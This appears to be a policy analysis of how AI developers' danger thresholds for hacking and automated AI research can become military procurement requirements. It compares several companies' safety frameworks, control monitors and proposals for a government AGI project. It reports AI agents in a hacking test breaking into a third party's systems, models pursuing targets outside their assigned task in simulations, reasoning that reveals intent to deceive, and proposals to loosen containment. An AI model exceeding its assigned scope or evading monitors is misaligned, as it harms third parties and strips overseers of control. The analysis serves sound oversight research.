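# When Dangerous AI Capabilities Become Military Requirements: Thresholds, Safeguards and Independent Evaluation

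## How a danger threshold can turn into a requirement

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into protected computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without human help. Most of these companies have published policies that name a level of such ability and promise extra safeguards once a model reaches it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want some of the same abilities, especially hacking, and a military purchase starts with a written statement of what the product must do. The same level of ability can therefore be a warning in a company's safety policy and a requirement in a government's order. It is unclear what then happens to the warning, the safeguards attached to it, and the people who judge whether a model has reached that level.

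### What AI developers mean by a threshold

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. For hacking, testers might give a model vulnerable software in a sealed environment and see whether it writes a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls over AI weaponization, proposes a test of this kind using the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of deliberately flawed programs. Another kind of evaluation, the uplift trial, measures how far a person gets with a dangerous task when an AI system helps. In both kinds, testers have to work to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, because a low score after a half-hearted attempt is no evidence of safety.

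Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a dangerous capability evaluation as one that assesses whether a system is approaching or has passed a threshold that unlocks severe harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) puts that threshold at the level where a capability becomes dangerous. This danger threshold, commonly called a "red line", works as a conditional promise that if the model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place or stop. Because nobody can run the tests constantly, developers also set a warning level short of the threshold, leaving a safety buffer measured in training compute or months.

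A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking danger thresholds to safeguards. Twelve companies had one when the evaluation group METR compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development. A California law, SB 53, also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess danger thresholds, and to comply with what they publish.

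*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that the companies have settled on roughly two thresholds for hacking. A model crosses the first if it gives people with little expertise significant help in mounting sophisticated attacks. A system crosses the second if it can carry out an entire attack with no human involved, from reconnaissance to control of the target network, a sequence security specialists call the cyber kill chain.

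The forum acknowledges that the frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, which matters when the customer is a government. A national intelligence agency is far from a novice, so a developer could remove the filters meant to stop novices for such an agency and still claim to honor the purpose of the first line. The developer could not make the same claim about the second line, because it concerns what the system does alone, whoever owns it.

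There are three kinds of safeguards, and it is important to distinguish them. Misuse safeguards (refusals, filters, usage rules, limits on access) stop people from using a model to cause harm. Security safeguards protect the model from theft or tampering. Control safeguards keep a system from doing things its operator did not intend and let a person stop it.

### What military buyers mean by a threshold

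A requirement is a written statement of what a purchased system must be able to do. *JCIDS Rewired* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, describes the requirements process as the first step in US defense acquisition, which determines what everyone later in the process will buy, build or develop. A requirement reverses the condition in a danger threshold, because the customer does not accept the system if it cannot do X.

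Military buyers also set thresholds. The Defense Department's SD-2 handbook, in a chapter available as eMilSpec's *Define Requirements*, defines a threshold as "the minimum acceptable value" that, in the user's judgment, the mission needs. A Department of Defense glossary defines the objective value as the desired operational goal, beyond which any further gain in usefulness does not justify more spending. *Requirements Rationale Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), gives the example of an attack aircraft that has to keep a two-way data link with a drone. The objective value is 100 km and the threshold is 50 km, so an aircraft whose link drops out at 40 km fails the requirement.

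So when a model is "over the threshold," an AI developer applies safeguards, while an acquisition officer accepts the model. Defense acquisition also has an upper limit, called the objective value, but it is defined by usefulness and cost, without regard to harm.

Requirements also need tests. The reference site AcqNotes explains in *Key Performance Parameter* that the most important requirements, key performance parameters, must be measurable and testable. An agency that wants hacking ability will therefore look for a hacking evaluation, and those safety researchers have built are an obvious place to start. *The LLM Mirage* warns that benchmarks can become policy instruments in practice, and recommends treating them as measurement claims that somebody has to defend.

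Much of this vocabulary developed within the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS, which the Pentagon abolished in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, gave the order on August 20. A version of the order dated November 7, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), gives the military services responsibility for their own requirements and orders the Joint Staff to rescind the JCIDS manuals within 120 days. The glossary's definition of an objective value comes from an old edition of the JCIDS instruction, so the order removes the rules behind that definition.

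The memo does not mention threshold or objective values, though, or replace them. It affects them by instructing the services to give acquisition staff more flexibility to trade performance for speed, lower cost or newer technology. The overhaul seems to have changed who writes the minimum and how binding it is, but not what "threshold" means. A softer minimum partly weakens the argument here, because it lets a program accept a less capable hacking tool if it arrives sooner. But the memo also sets every organization one "simple test", whether it is accelerating delivery, and rules out new review layers that could slow fielding.

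### When the two rules collide

Suppose testers score hacking ability from 0 to 100. A developer sets its danger threshold at 60 and promises safeguards for any model that scores at or above it. An agency then writes a requirement with a threshold value of 60 and an objective value of 80. The promise and the requirement are logically compatible, since a vendor could meet both by selling a model that scores 70 with every promised safeguard installed.

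The developer's threshold and the buyer's requirement conflict when a safeguard lowers the model's score. Developers try to measure what a model could do at its limit, whereas a buyer cares about the product as delivered. A model with an underlying score of 70 that refuses half of the agency's tasks may deliver 35, and the agency rejects it. Misuse safeguards are the most likely to lower the score, while strong locks on the model's files should hinder operators little. Control safeguards fall somewhere in between, because requiring a person to approve each step of an intrusion slows it down but also makes it less likely to hit the wrong network. If the developer promised to halt rather than add a safeguard, no product can satisfy both that promise and the agency's requirement.

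Real danger thresholds are seldom this precise. Most are defined in words rather than numbers, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that words like "significant" leave each developer to judge how much help to attackers is too much. A developer has a reason to judge leniently when a large customer wants a model that would cross the threshold.

Turning a danger threshold into a purchase requirement also changes which testing error matters most. Safety testers most need to avoid scores that are too low, so seven of the twelve policies METR compared promise full elicitation. A buyer has to watch for scores that are too high, since vendors profit from them. A demanding military customer might draw out a model's abilities more thoroughly than its developer did, which would improve safety provided someone outside the purchase learns the result.

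The pressure should be greatest in a superiority-driven program, meaning a government program whose stated purpose is a military or intelligence advantage over rivals. A Pentagon contract for invoice-sorting software does not qualify. Because advantage is relative, a rival's progress can turn an objective value into the new minimum, so no fixed score stays high enough permanently. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and calls the urgency appropriate. Alignment here means that a system pursues the objectives its operators intended. China's armed forces are working language models into their own command and intelligence systems. If an agency declined to buy such abilities, they would still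 exist and someone else would have the advantage.

"Autonomy", like "threshold", needs care because it has two meanings here. In the safety frameworks it usually means model autonomy, an AI system's ability to carry out long tasks without human help. METR lists automated AI research and self-replication across servers among the risks that developers track. In debates about weapons, autonomy means selecting and engaging targets without a person. A system can have one kind without the other. An agent that runs machine-learning experiments unsupervised for a week has a lot of model autonomy but controls no weapon, while a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by fixed rules is an autonomous weapon with almost no model autonomy. The "autonomous cyberattack" in the company frameworks is an example of model autonomy.

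### Three claims and their tests

The closest published argument to this one is in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute. They take two terms from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will bear, and a risk threshold is the level of exposure above which someone must act. Starr wanted numbers, and for nuclear power he recommended an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also held that in a democracy the technologist measures the risk and others decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China has weakened the thresholds for military AI, and that companies with an interest in the outcome now both set and judge them.

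Their one institutional example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to build an evaluation framework for large AI models in defense. The task force took a "capabilities evaluation" approach and ended with the creation of a cell for rapid experimentation. This gives the argument some support, but it shows a change of emphasis, not that any particular danger threshold was set aside. Their paper also relies on doubts about whether the models can do what their makers advertise. For hacking, those doubts now look weak, since CNAS, a year later, treats rapid progress in autonomous cyber capability as a fact to plan around. Their history complicates any simple version of the argument, because Starr's strict thresholds came out of the nuclear arms race, when rivalry did not stop engineers from setting limits.

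The argument here is narrower than theirs. It concerns a level of capability that changes from a warning into a goal, whatever happens to society's general tolerance of risk. This change can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A unit asks for a tool that works, a vendor reports its best score, and an evaluator runs the tests that someone will fund. CNAS gives an example of good intentions producing a bad result. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text sometimes reveals an intent to deceive. If government buyers who want a safer model penalize such passages, developers have a reason to train models to stop producing them, which can hide the problem without fixing it.

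The first of the argument's three claims is that the threshold stops triggering caution. Good evidence would be a record that a model reached the threshold and the promised safeguard or halt did not follow, or a requirement for the capability that leaves out the protections the developer had tied to it. The sale of a model above the threshold proves little by itself, because most frameworks permit one once safeguards are in place. A revised threshold is also weak evidence, because all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates, and developers do learn more over time. It would be stronger evidence if a company changed its threshold just as a customer asked for a capability beyond it. The claim is weaker wherever reaching a threshold led to new protections that also covered government users, or wherever an agency delayed or refused a system because it was too capable.

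The second claim is that safeguards tied to the threshold come to count as defects, which can be checked in contracts, solicitations and scoring rules. A test that scores a refusal as a failed task would support the claim, as would an official who describes usage limits as a fault in the product. The strength of the evidence depends on which of the three kinds of safeguard is involved. A filter that stops a criminal also stops an authorized military operator, and removing it for the operator may be sensible. CNAS points out that national security work routinely calls for secrecy and deception, which developers train their models to avoid. Removing safeguards against loss of control would be much stronger evidence. CNAS sees pressure to loosen these too, since a hacking system that now runs in a sealed environment would be most effective with direct access to the open internet.

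One argument against this claim is that the military itself wants equipment that does what its operators intend. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. CNAS notes that failures like this one drove decades of investment in testing. The Defense Department's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, defines thresholds for acceptable risk, so a buyer can write a safeguard into a requirement and reject any system that lacks it. Documents that do this for AI would be strong evidence against the claim.

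The third claim is that the evaluator comes to depend on the customer. An evaluation is independent when those who judge a system gain nothing from the verdict and can publish it or act on it. Evidence for the claim would be one body that sets the threshold, pays for the test and wants the product, or an evaluator whose next contract depends on its last result. An outside evaluator with the power to publish an unwelcome finding or block a purchase would be evidence against it, and one that had actually done either would be stronger evidence. This claim will be the hardest of the three to settle from public records. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that companies keep secret how they build a model and militaries classify how they use it. An evaluator's silence may therefore mean that it is dependent, or only that its honest report is classified.

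## Company safety frameworks: thresholds that trigger safeguards

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish frameworks that tie danger thresholds to safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for hacking, Google DeepMind's has one and Anthropic's has none. All three have at least one threshold for AI that can do the work of AI researchers.

### The thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, and the company was still applying its definitions in September 2026. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft, install misuse safeguards before releasing it to customers, and install safeguards against misalignment before using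 it widely inside the company. Cybersecurity is the only field in which the High level triggers the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

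OpenAI rates a model High for AI research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A High rating triggers only security safeguards. Critical means fully automated AI research and again triggers a halt. OpenAI would infer it from a superhuman research agent, or from new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months running. The company also studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a many-step task such as a cyberattack without direction, but has set no threshold for it.

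Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one automated research. None covers hacking. Version 2.2, from 2025, had no hacking threshold either and listed cyber operations only as something to investigate. Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, was therefore not based on any of these thresholds.

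The automated-research threshold covers systems that could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic gives weapons development as an example of such a field, but for now it tests only for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also crosses the threshold if automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

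Doubling is a stricter test than it sounds because two years of normal progress must happen in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and get 3 times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. Progress has doubled only if they make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. In July Anthropic added that steady progress does not count, even if it would have slowed without AI.

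What a company considers dangerous comes closest to what a government wants when AI could shift the balance of power. Anthropic treats a rapid shift as part of the hazard, and a government program that seeks superiority exists to shift that balance.

Crossing the threshold has weaker consequences at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic alignment assessments and published risk reports. The industry recommendations are more demanding and call for a strong argument that no user, including teams backed by "top-tier states", becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

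The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. It has two thresholds for AI research, one for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and one for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. A model that reaches a threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, which a company governance body must approve before release. The framework also recommends raising security to roughly level two on the research organization RAND's five-level scale for models that reach the cyber threshold, and level four for those that reach the full automation threshold.

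### A threshold decision, step by step

OpenAI's release of its Astra model in September 2026 shows how such a decision works. The process starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause severe harm and how. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat model. For Critical hacking ability, OpenAI is concerned that a single actor could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

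Testing comes next. Each automated test has a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold, and experts can follow up with slower investigations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions with experts, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

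Elicitation matters at this stage because an attacker might get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and treating the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. A military buyer would want a similar figure. OpenAI in effect already sells Astra with two levels of hacking ability. Its published scores are for the version that approved defenders get through an access program called Daybreak Blue, not the one ordinary customers get.

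Anthropic's first policy set a numerical margin for error, calling for a sixfold buffer in training scale between a tested model and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped that figure in 2024 because it could not predict capabilities well enough to justify it. OpenAI instead relies on the burden of proof, applying safeguards before it has confirmed that a model has reached a threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. From then on, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, more than three weeks before it determined whether the model was Critical.

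Each company makes this decision itself. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive can also decide without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. Outside experts test the model if OpenAI thinks testing is warranted and can arrange it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

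It is debatable whether Astra's threshold triggered the promised halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Smaller training runs continued. The pause was also a response to what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, named after the AI platform, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, formally declared Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3.

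This slowdown is costly by OpenAI's account, but it does not halt development. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. As of August 18, it was still planning that update.

Even so, the case is evidence against the claim that a threshold stops triggering caution, at least under commercial pressure. In a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced hacking functions and added monitors that stop the model if it seems to be exceeding its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses. The safeguards therefore applied to at least some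 government users.

### When a competitor moves first

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) described this as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival already had. The clause is narrower than that description suggests, because it lets OpenAI reduce safeguards but not remove them. Still, the 2025 version loosened the rules both by adding this clause and by dropping OpenAI's earlier promise, which Fortune also noted, not to release any model above "medium" risk.

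Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the policy's first version promised to pause if the company could not get adequate safeguards ready in time. In February 2026, version 3.0 ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers set the pace.

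Anthropic's present policy firmly commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The situation most like an arms race is one in which several developers are close together and some lack strong safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though it may choose to. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks other developers pose, the board and the trust must approve.

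Google DeepMind's framework has a similar condition. The company recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, and says its own decision to adopt them may depend on whether other developers do.

None of these clauses mentions military rivals, but a foreign state's laboratory could count as another developer. OpenAI's conditions would then be hard to meet, because the company would need proof of what a secret program had built, and the government agency most likely to have that proof might not let OpenAI publish it. Anthropic's commitments have the opposite weakness, because uncertainty about a secret rival makes it harder to establish that Anthropic is ahead, which weakens the case for delay.

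In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He rejects a general halt, partly because he says authoritarian states must not build AI first. On November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Because the pause applies to general release, selected customers, including governments, may still be able to get newer models.

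Anthropic has also changed its thresholds as models approached them. In 2025 it had a threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the threshold for automated research is now AI that could replace the entire research staff or double the pace of progress. The change is weak evidence of military influence, even though it looks bad. Anthropic's stated reason concerned other developers, not a customer, and the new policy keeps a separate threshold for misaligned AI that could carry out sabotage.

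### Exceptions for trusted users

OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy both let the company relax misuse safeguards for users it trusts, though neither exempts governments as such. One argument OpenAI accepts for a model's safety is that the people who get access will not use it to cause severe harm. The evidence can include identity checks, an established customer relationship or usage rules written for that customer. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the automated filters that block dangerous answers. Since 2024 it has also accepted access controls and monitoring for such users in place of the more intensive testing it requires for a general release.

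Anthropic made a more explicit exception in its usage policy, which is separate from its safety framework. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use its models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. It still banned those agencies from using the models to design weapons or carry out malicious cyber operations. Such terms can change with each contract, and Anthropic later had a dispute with the Pentagon over them.

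Anthropic's safety policy requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Secrecy is a bigger problem. Anthropic may redact its public risk reports to comply with national security restrictions or contractual obligations, and outside reviewers must keep national security matters confidential, though they can publish their disagreements and comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need, so excellent hacking ability alone would not trigger a review.

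### If the user is lawful

The best objection to the argument about inverted thresholds is that these thresholds were never bans. OpenAI notes in its change log that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. A developer that finds a dangerous ability, keeps it from criminals and supplies it to a lawful government has arguably used its framework as intended. The government may use the ability to find flaws in hospital or power-plant software before an enemy does.

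The argument is stronger for some thresholds than others, because the risk a model adds depends on how much more a person can do with it than without it. Anthropic makes this distinction for chemical and biological weapons. One of its thresholds concerns people with an undergraduate's knowledge, and the other concerns a team with millions of dollars, for whom the model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Similarly, a hacking model gives a new ability to a novice who cannot write an exploit, while an intelligence agency that already employs exploit writers can use it to produce more exploits faster.

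So a threshold written for novices is little help in judging how much a model would add to an agency's abilities. OpenAI's High level for hacking is more relevant, because it concerns bottlenecks to scaling up operations, which agencies also face. A hundred skilled people can run only a limited number of intrusions at once, and a model that removes that limit lets the agency run more, lawfully or not.

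Authorization also does nothing to stop the model from acting against its user's wishes. OpenAI lists this as one of the two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm, and adds that it could happen without a malicious user. The Hugging Face incident came from an authorized test. OpenAI later built simulated versions of the same situation, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests that imitated the original environment, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the tests covered only one kind of temptation, in a simulation. Astra also has monitors that OpenAI designed and runs. If a copy ran on a classified network, the agency would have to run equivalent monitors or go without them.

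Theft also remains a risk, even when an organization is entitled to hold a dangerous capability. In 2017 hackers published an exploit taken from the National Security Agency, and others soon used it in WannaCry, a self-spreading attack that disrupted British hospitals. An AI model that can produce many exploits would be a more attractive target, and each additional place that stores it has to be as secure as the developer. At its automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly equivalent to RAND's level four, calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime.

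Escalation is harder to fit into the frameworks. An agency might use the model as intended and still provoke retaliation or shut down a civilian system connected to a military one. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without an exception for lawful operations. But none of its listed safeguards would help much against harm from a successful, authorized operation. Anthropic's concern about the balance of power is more relevant, but its tests measure the automation of AI research, not what a state does with the results.

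The objection therefore holds for many misuse safeguards, but not for security and control safeguards, because the dangers they address do not depend on whether the user is lawful. It does not justify a contract that removes security and control safeguards as well.

### How safe is safe enough?

Even without a military customer, the frameworks fall short of risk management practice in safety-critical industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria based on that practice. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from all the frameworks would still have scored 52%.

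Almost none of the companies stated a quantitative risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly probability that a model contributes to more than a thousand deaths. A company with such a tolerance could work out what capability would make the risk too high and how well its safeguards must perform. The study also found that companies generally failed to specify capability thresholds for pausing development. METR had found conditions for halting in eight frameworks, but the two results are compatible if many of those conditions are vague. The scores, which predate Anthropic's rewrite, measure only what the documents contain, so a company could score badly and still be cautious in practice.

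Astra shows why the missing number matters. If the model refuses 91.5% of the requests in a test, it complies with 8.5%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often attackers try, what they get and how much harm is tolerable. OpenAI's framework requires a performance threshold for each safeguard but gives no figures, and its standard for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework commits OpenAI to little. A developer under pressure from a customer could meet such a standard simply by deciding that its existing safeguards were sufficient.

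For Khlaaf and Myers West, the main problem is that capability thresholds were never safety thresholds in the engineering sense. An engineer starts with the harm a society will tolerate, then asks how likely a particular system is to exceed it in a particular use. A capability evaluation shows what a model can do, not how often it will fail. On their account, a danger threshold is therefore a poor safety limit even if nobody turns it into a goal. They call replacing established safety methods with capability evaluations "safety revisionism", and argue that it has helped military AI avoid the standards that other defense systems must meet.

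They are right about the missing tolerance, and the scoring study supports them. They go too far if they mean that capability thresholds do nothing, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its safeguards after a capability finding. Their claim about military standards needs more evidence than the one task force they cite. They would need to identify a program that used a company's capability tests in place of the hazard analysis that defense standards normally require.

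The disagreement affects what a government should do. If the problem is that buyers want the capabilities the thresholds warn about, it helps if someone other than the buyer judges whether a model has crossed them. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, the government should decide how much risk is acceptable before any model is tested, as the United States did with numerical safety limits for its nuclear weapons.

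## Proposals for a government AGI project: autonomy as a milestone

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government start a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which quotes the recommendation, argues against such a race. Such a program would have good reason to want AI that can do the work of AI researchers, a capability that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat as a danger threshold.

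### What the projects would deliver and what would stop them

The commission recommended multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies and the government's highest priority rating for their supplies, but it set no condition for stopping the project.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted such a program five months earlier in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, probably by contracting with the leading companies, and to have superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by 2030. The project would win the race against authoritarian states, keep spies from stealing the models and rebuild the US armed forces around the new technology. He wanted it to build defenses first, for example against superhuman hacking and drone attacks on the nuclear deterrent.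 He presented this mainly as a forecast, and thought the project was inevitable whether or not it turned out well.

Harris and Harris (2025), who interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, present the most detailed plan in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Their top priority is a substantial lead over China and every other adversary. A key objective is an AI-powered "denial" capability, the details of which they redacted, that would let the United States stabilize the strategic situation. They also want US agencies to actively slow China's progress, and they expect the project to run offensive operations from its first day.

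Of the three, only Harris and Harris name grounds for halting. They say the project should be able to stop if it finds signs of a serious security breach, if technical evidence suggests that a superintelligence would be too hard to control under current conditions, or if oversight is at serious risk of failing. They set no numerical thresholds for these conditions. Their estimate of the danger draws on 12 current or former company researchers, who typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10% and 80%. Unless someone decides in advance how much risk is too much, a project could meet the second condition from the start and still continue.

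None of these grounds is a capability threshold. Harris and Harris use capability thresholds for smaller precautions, such as forbidding anyone to query a model alone once tests show that it is highly persuasive. When the project expects a training run to produce significant weapons capabilities, they want several leaders, representing strategy, security and control, to sign off. A weapons capability would prompt a review, but some of the reviewers would be there to argue for its value.

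They also want someone with technical expertise to assess the risks of loosening containment, the measures that keep an AI system inside its assigned environment. According to a footnote, the project might loosen containment so that a system can support offensive hacking. This gives some support to the claim that safeguards come to be treated as defects, and such evidence matters most for control safeguards like containment. But the plan raises loosening only as a possibility and would have an expert review the risks.

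Aschenbrenner proposes no rule for when to stop. He wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, and he imagines its leaders facing ambiguous measurements of the newest model. Delaying the next training run by three months would give them more confidence, but they then receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He does not say what they should do, only that the decision needs a more serious chain of command than a startup's.

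### Why automated research produces the lead

Both detailed plans aim to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. Developers build models that can do research, then run many copies at once. The copies build better models, which do better research. Aschenbrenner pictures a hundred million AI researchers making ten years of progress in one. Harris and Harris heard the same approach described by people inside the leading companies, whose plans for controlling the result were much vaguer.

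Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China and both progress at the normal rate. The United States then automates its research and moves ten times as fast. After six months it has made five years of normal progress and China half a year, so its lead has grown from one year to five and a half. If China then automates too, each month that the United States pauses shrinks its lead by ten months. Reaching the threshold therefore means that a pause shrinks the lead much faster, just when the people responsible for control have the least time to keep up.

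A company can also want the capability that its own framework warns about. SmarterX, an AI training company, reports that OpenAI has an internal target for AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by 2028. Automated research can become a milestone without military rivalry, but rivalry changes who would benefit from a pause and who learns that the project has reached the milestone.

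If tests showed that automation had doubled the pace of AI research, this would cross a danger threshold at Anthropic, which would tell the board and the trust and include the finding in a public risk report. The same result would not by itself trigger a halt at OpenAI.

The commission did not specify how the same finding would be reported. Its program would presumably report to the officials and members of Congress who funded it, and they would have good reason to see a doubling as progress. In Aschenbrenner's project, the finding would go up the chain of command and be considered alongside the latest intelligence on China. Harris and Harris want researchers who work on control to brief the project's leaders directly, with whistleblower protection, because company managers filter what the government hears. This would give the leaders an honest warning, but the plan does not oblige them to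 act on it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats the finding as a warning. If a doubling were on the project's list of capabilities to report, staff would have to notify the project's oversight board, designated officials in the executive branch, internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk. The research could continue only within a speed limit approved by the board.

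### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that these assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The jump in military capability would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one, and large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. The second assumption is that states are reasonably rational, know what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival.

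They first argue that the project could lead to war, because China might attack the data centers before the project finished if it believed the project would soon leave it defenseless. China would have no reason to attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States could try to keep its own project secret, but this is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. China might also hold back if it believed it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead that gave it time for safety work.

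The next danger is loss of control. A system that can defeat the armed forces of great powers would also threaten the state that built it. The advantage assumption makes control both more important and harder. To beat every other country's AI, the system must improve extremely fast, possibly because automated research speeds up further research, and methods of control may not keep up. Competition would also shift money and people from work on control to work on capability.

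Even a successful project would give a few people enough power to overwhelm the democratic institutions it was meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer that nobody race. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

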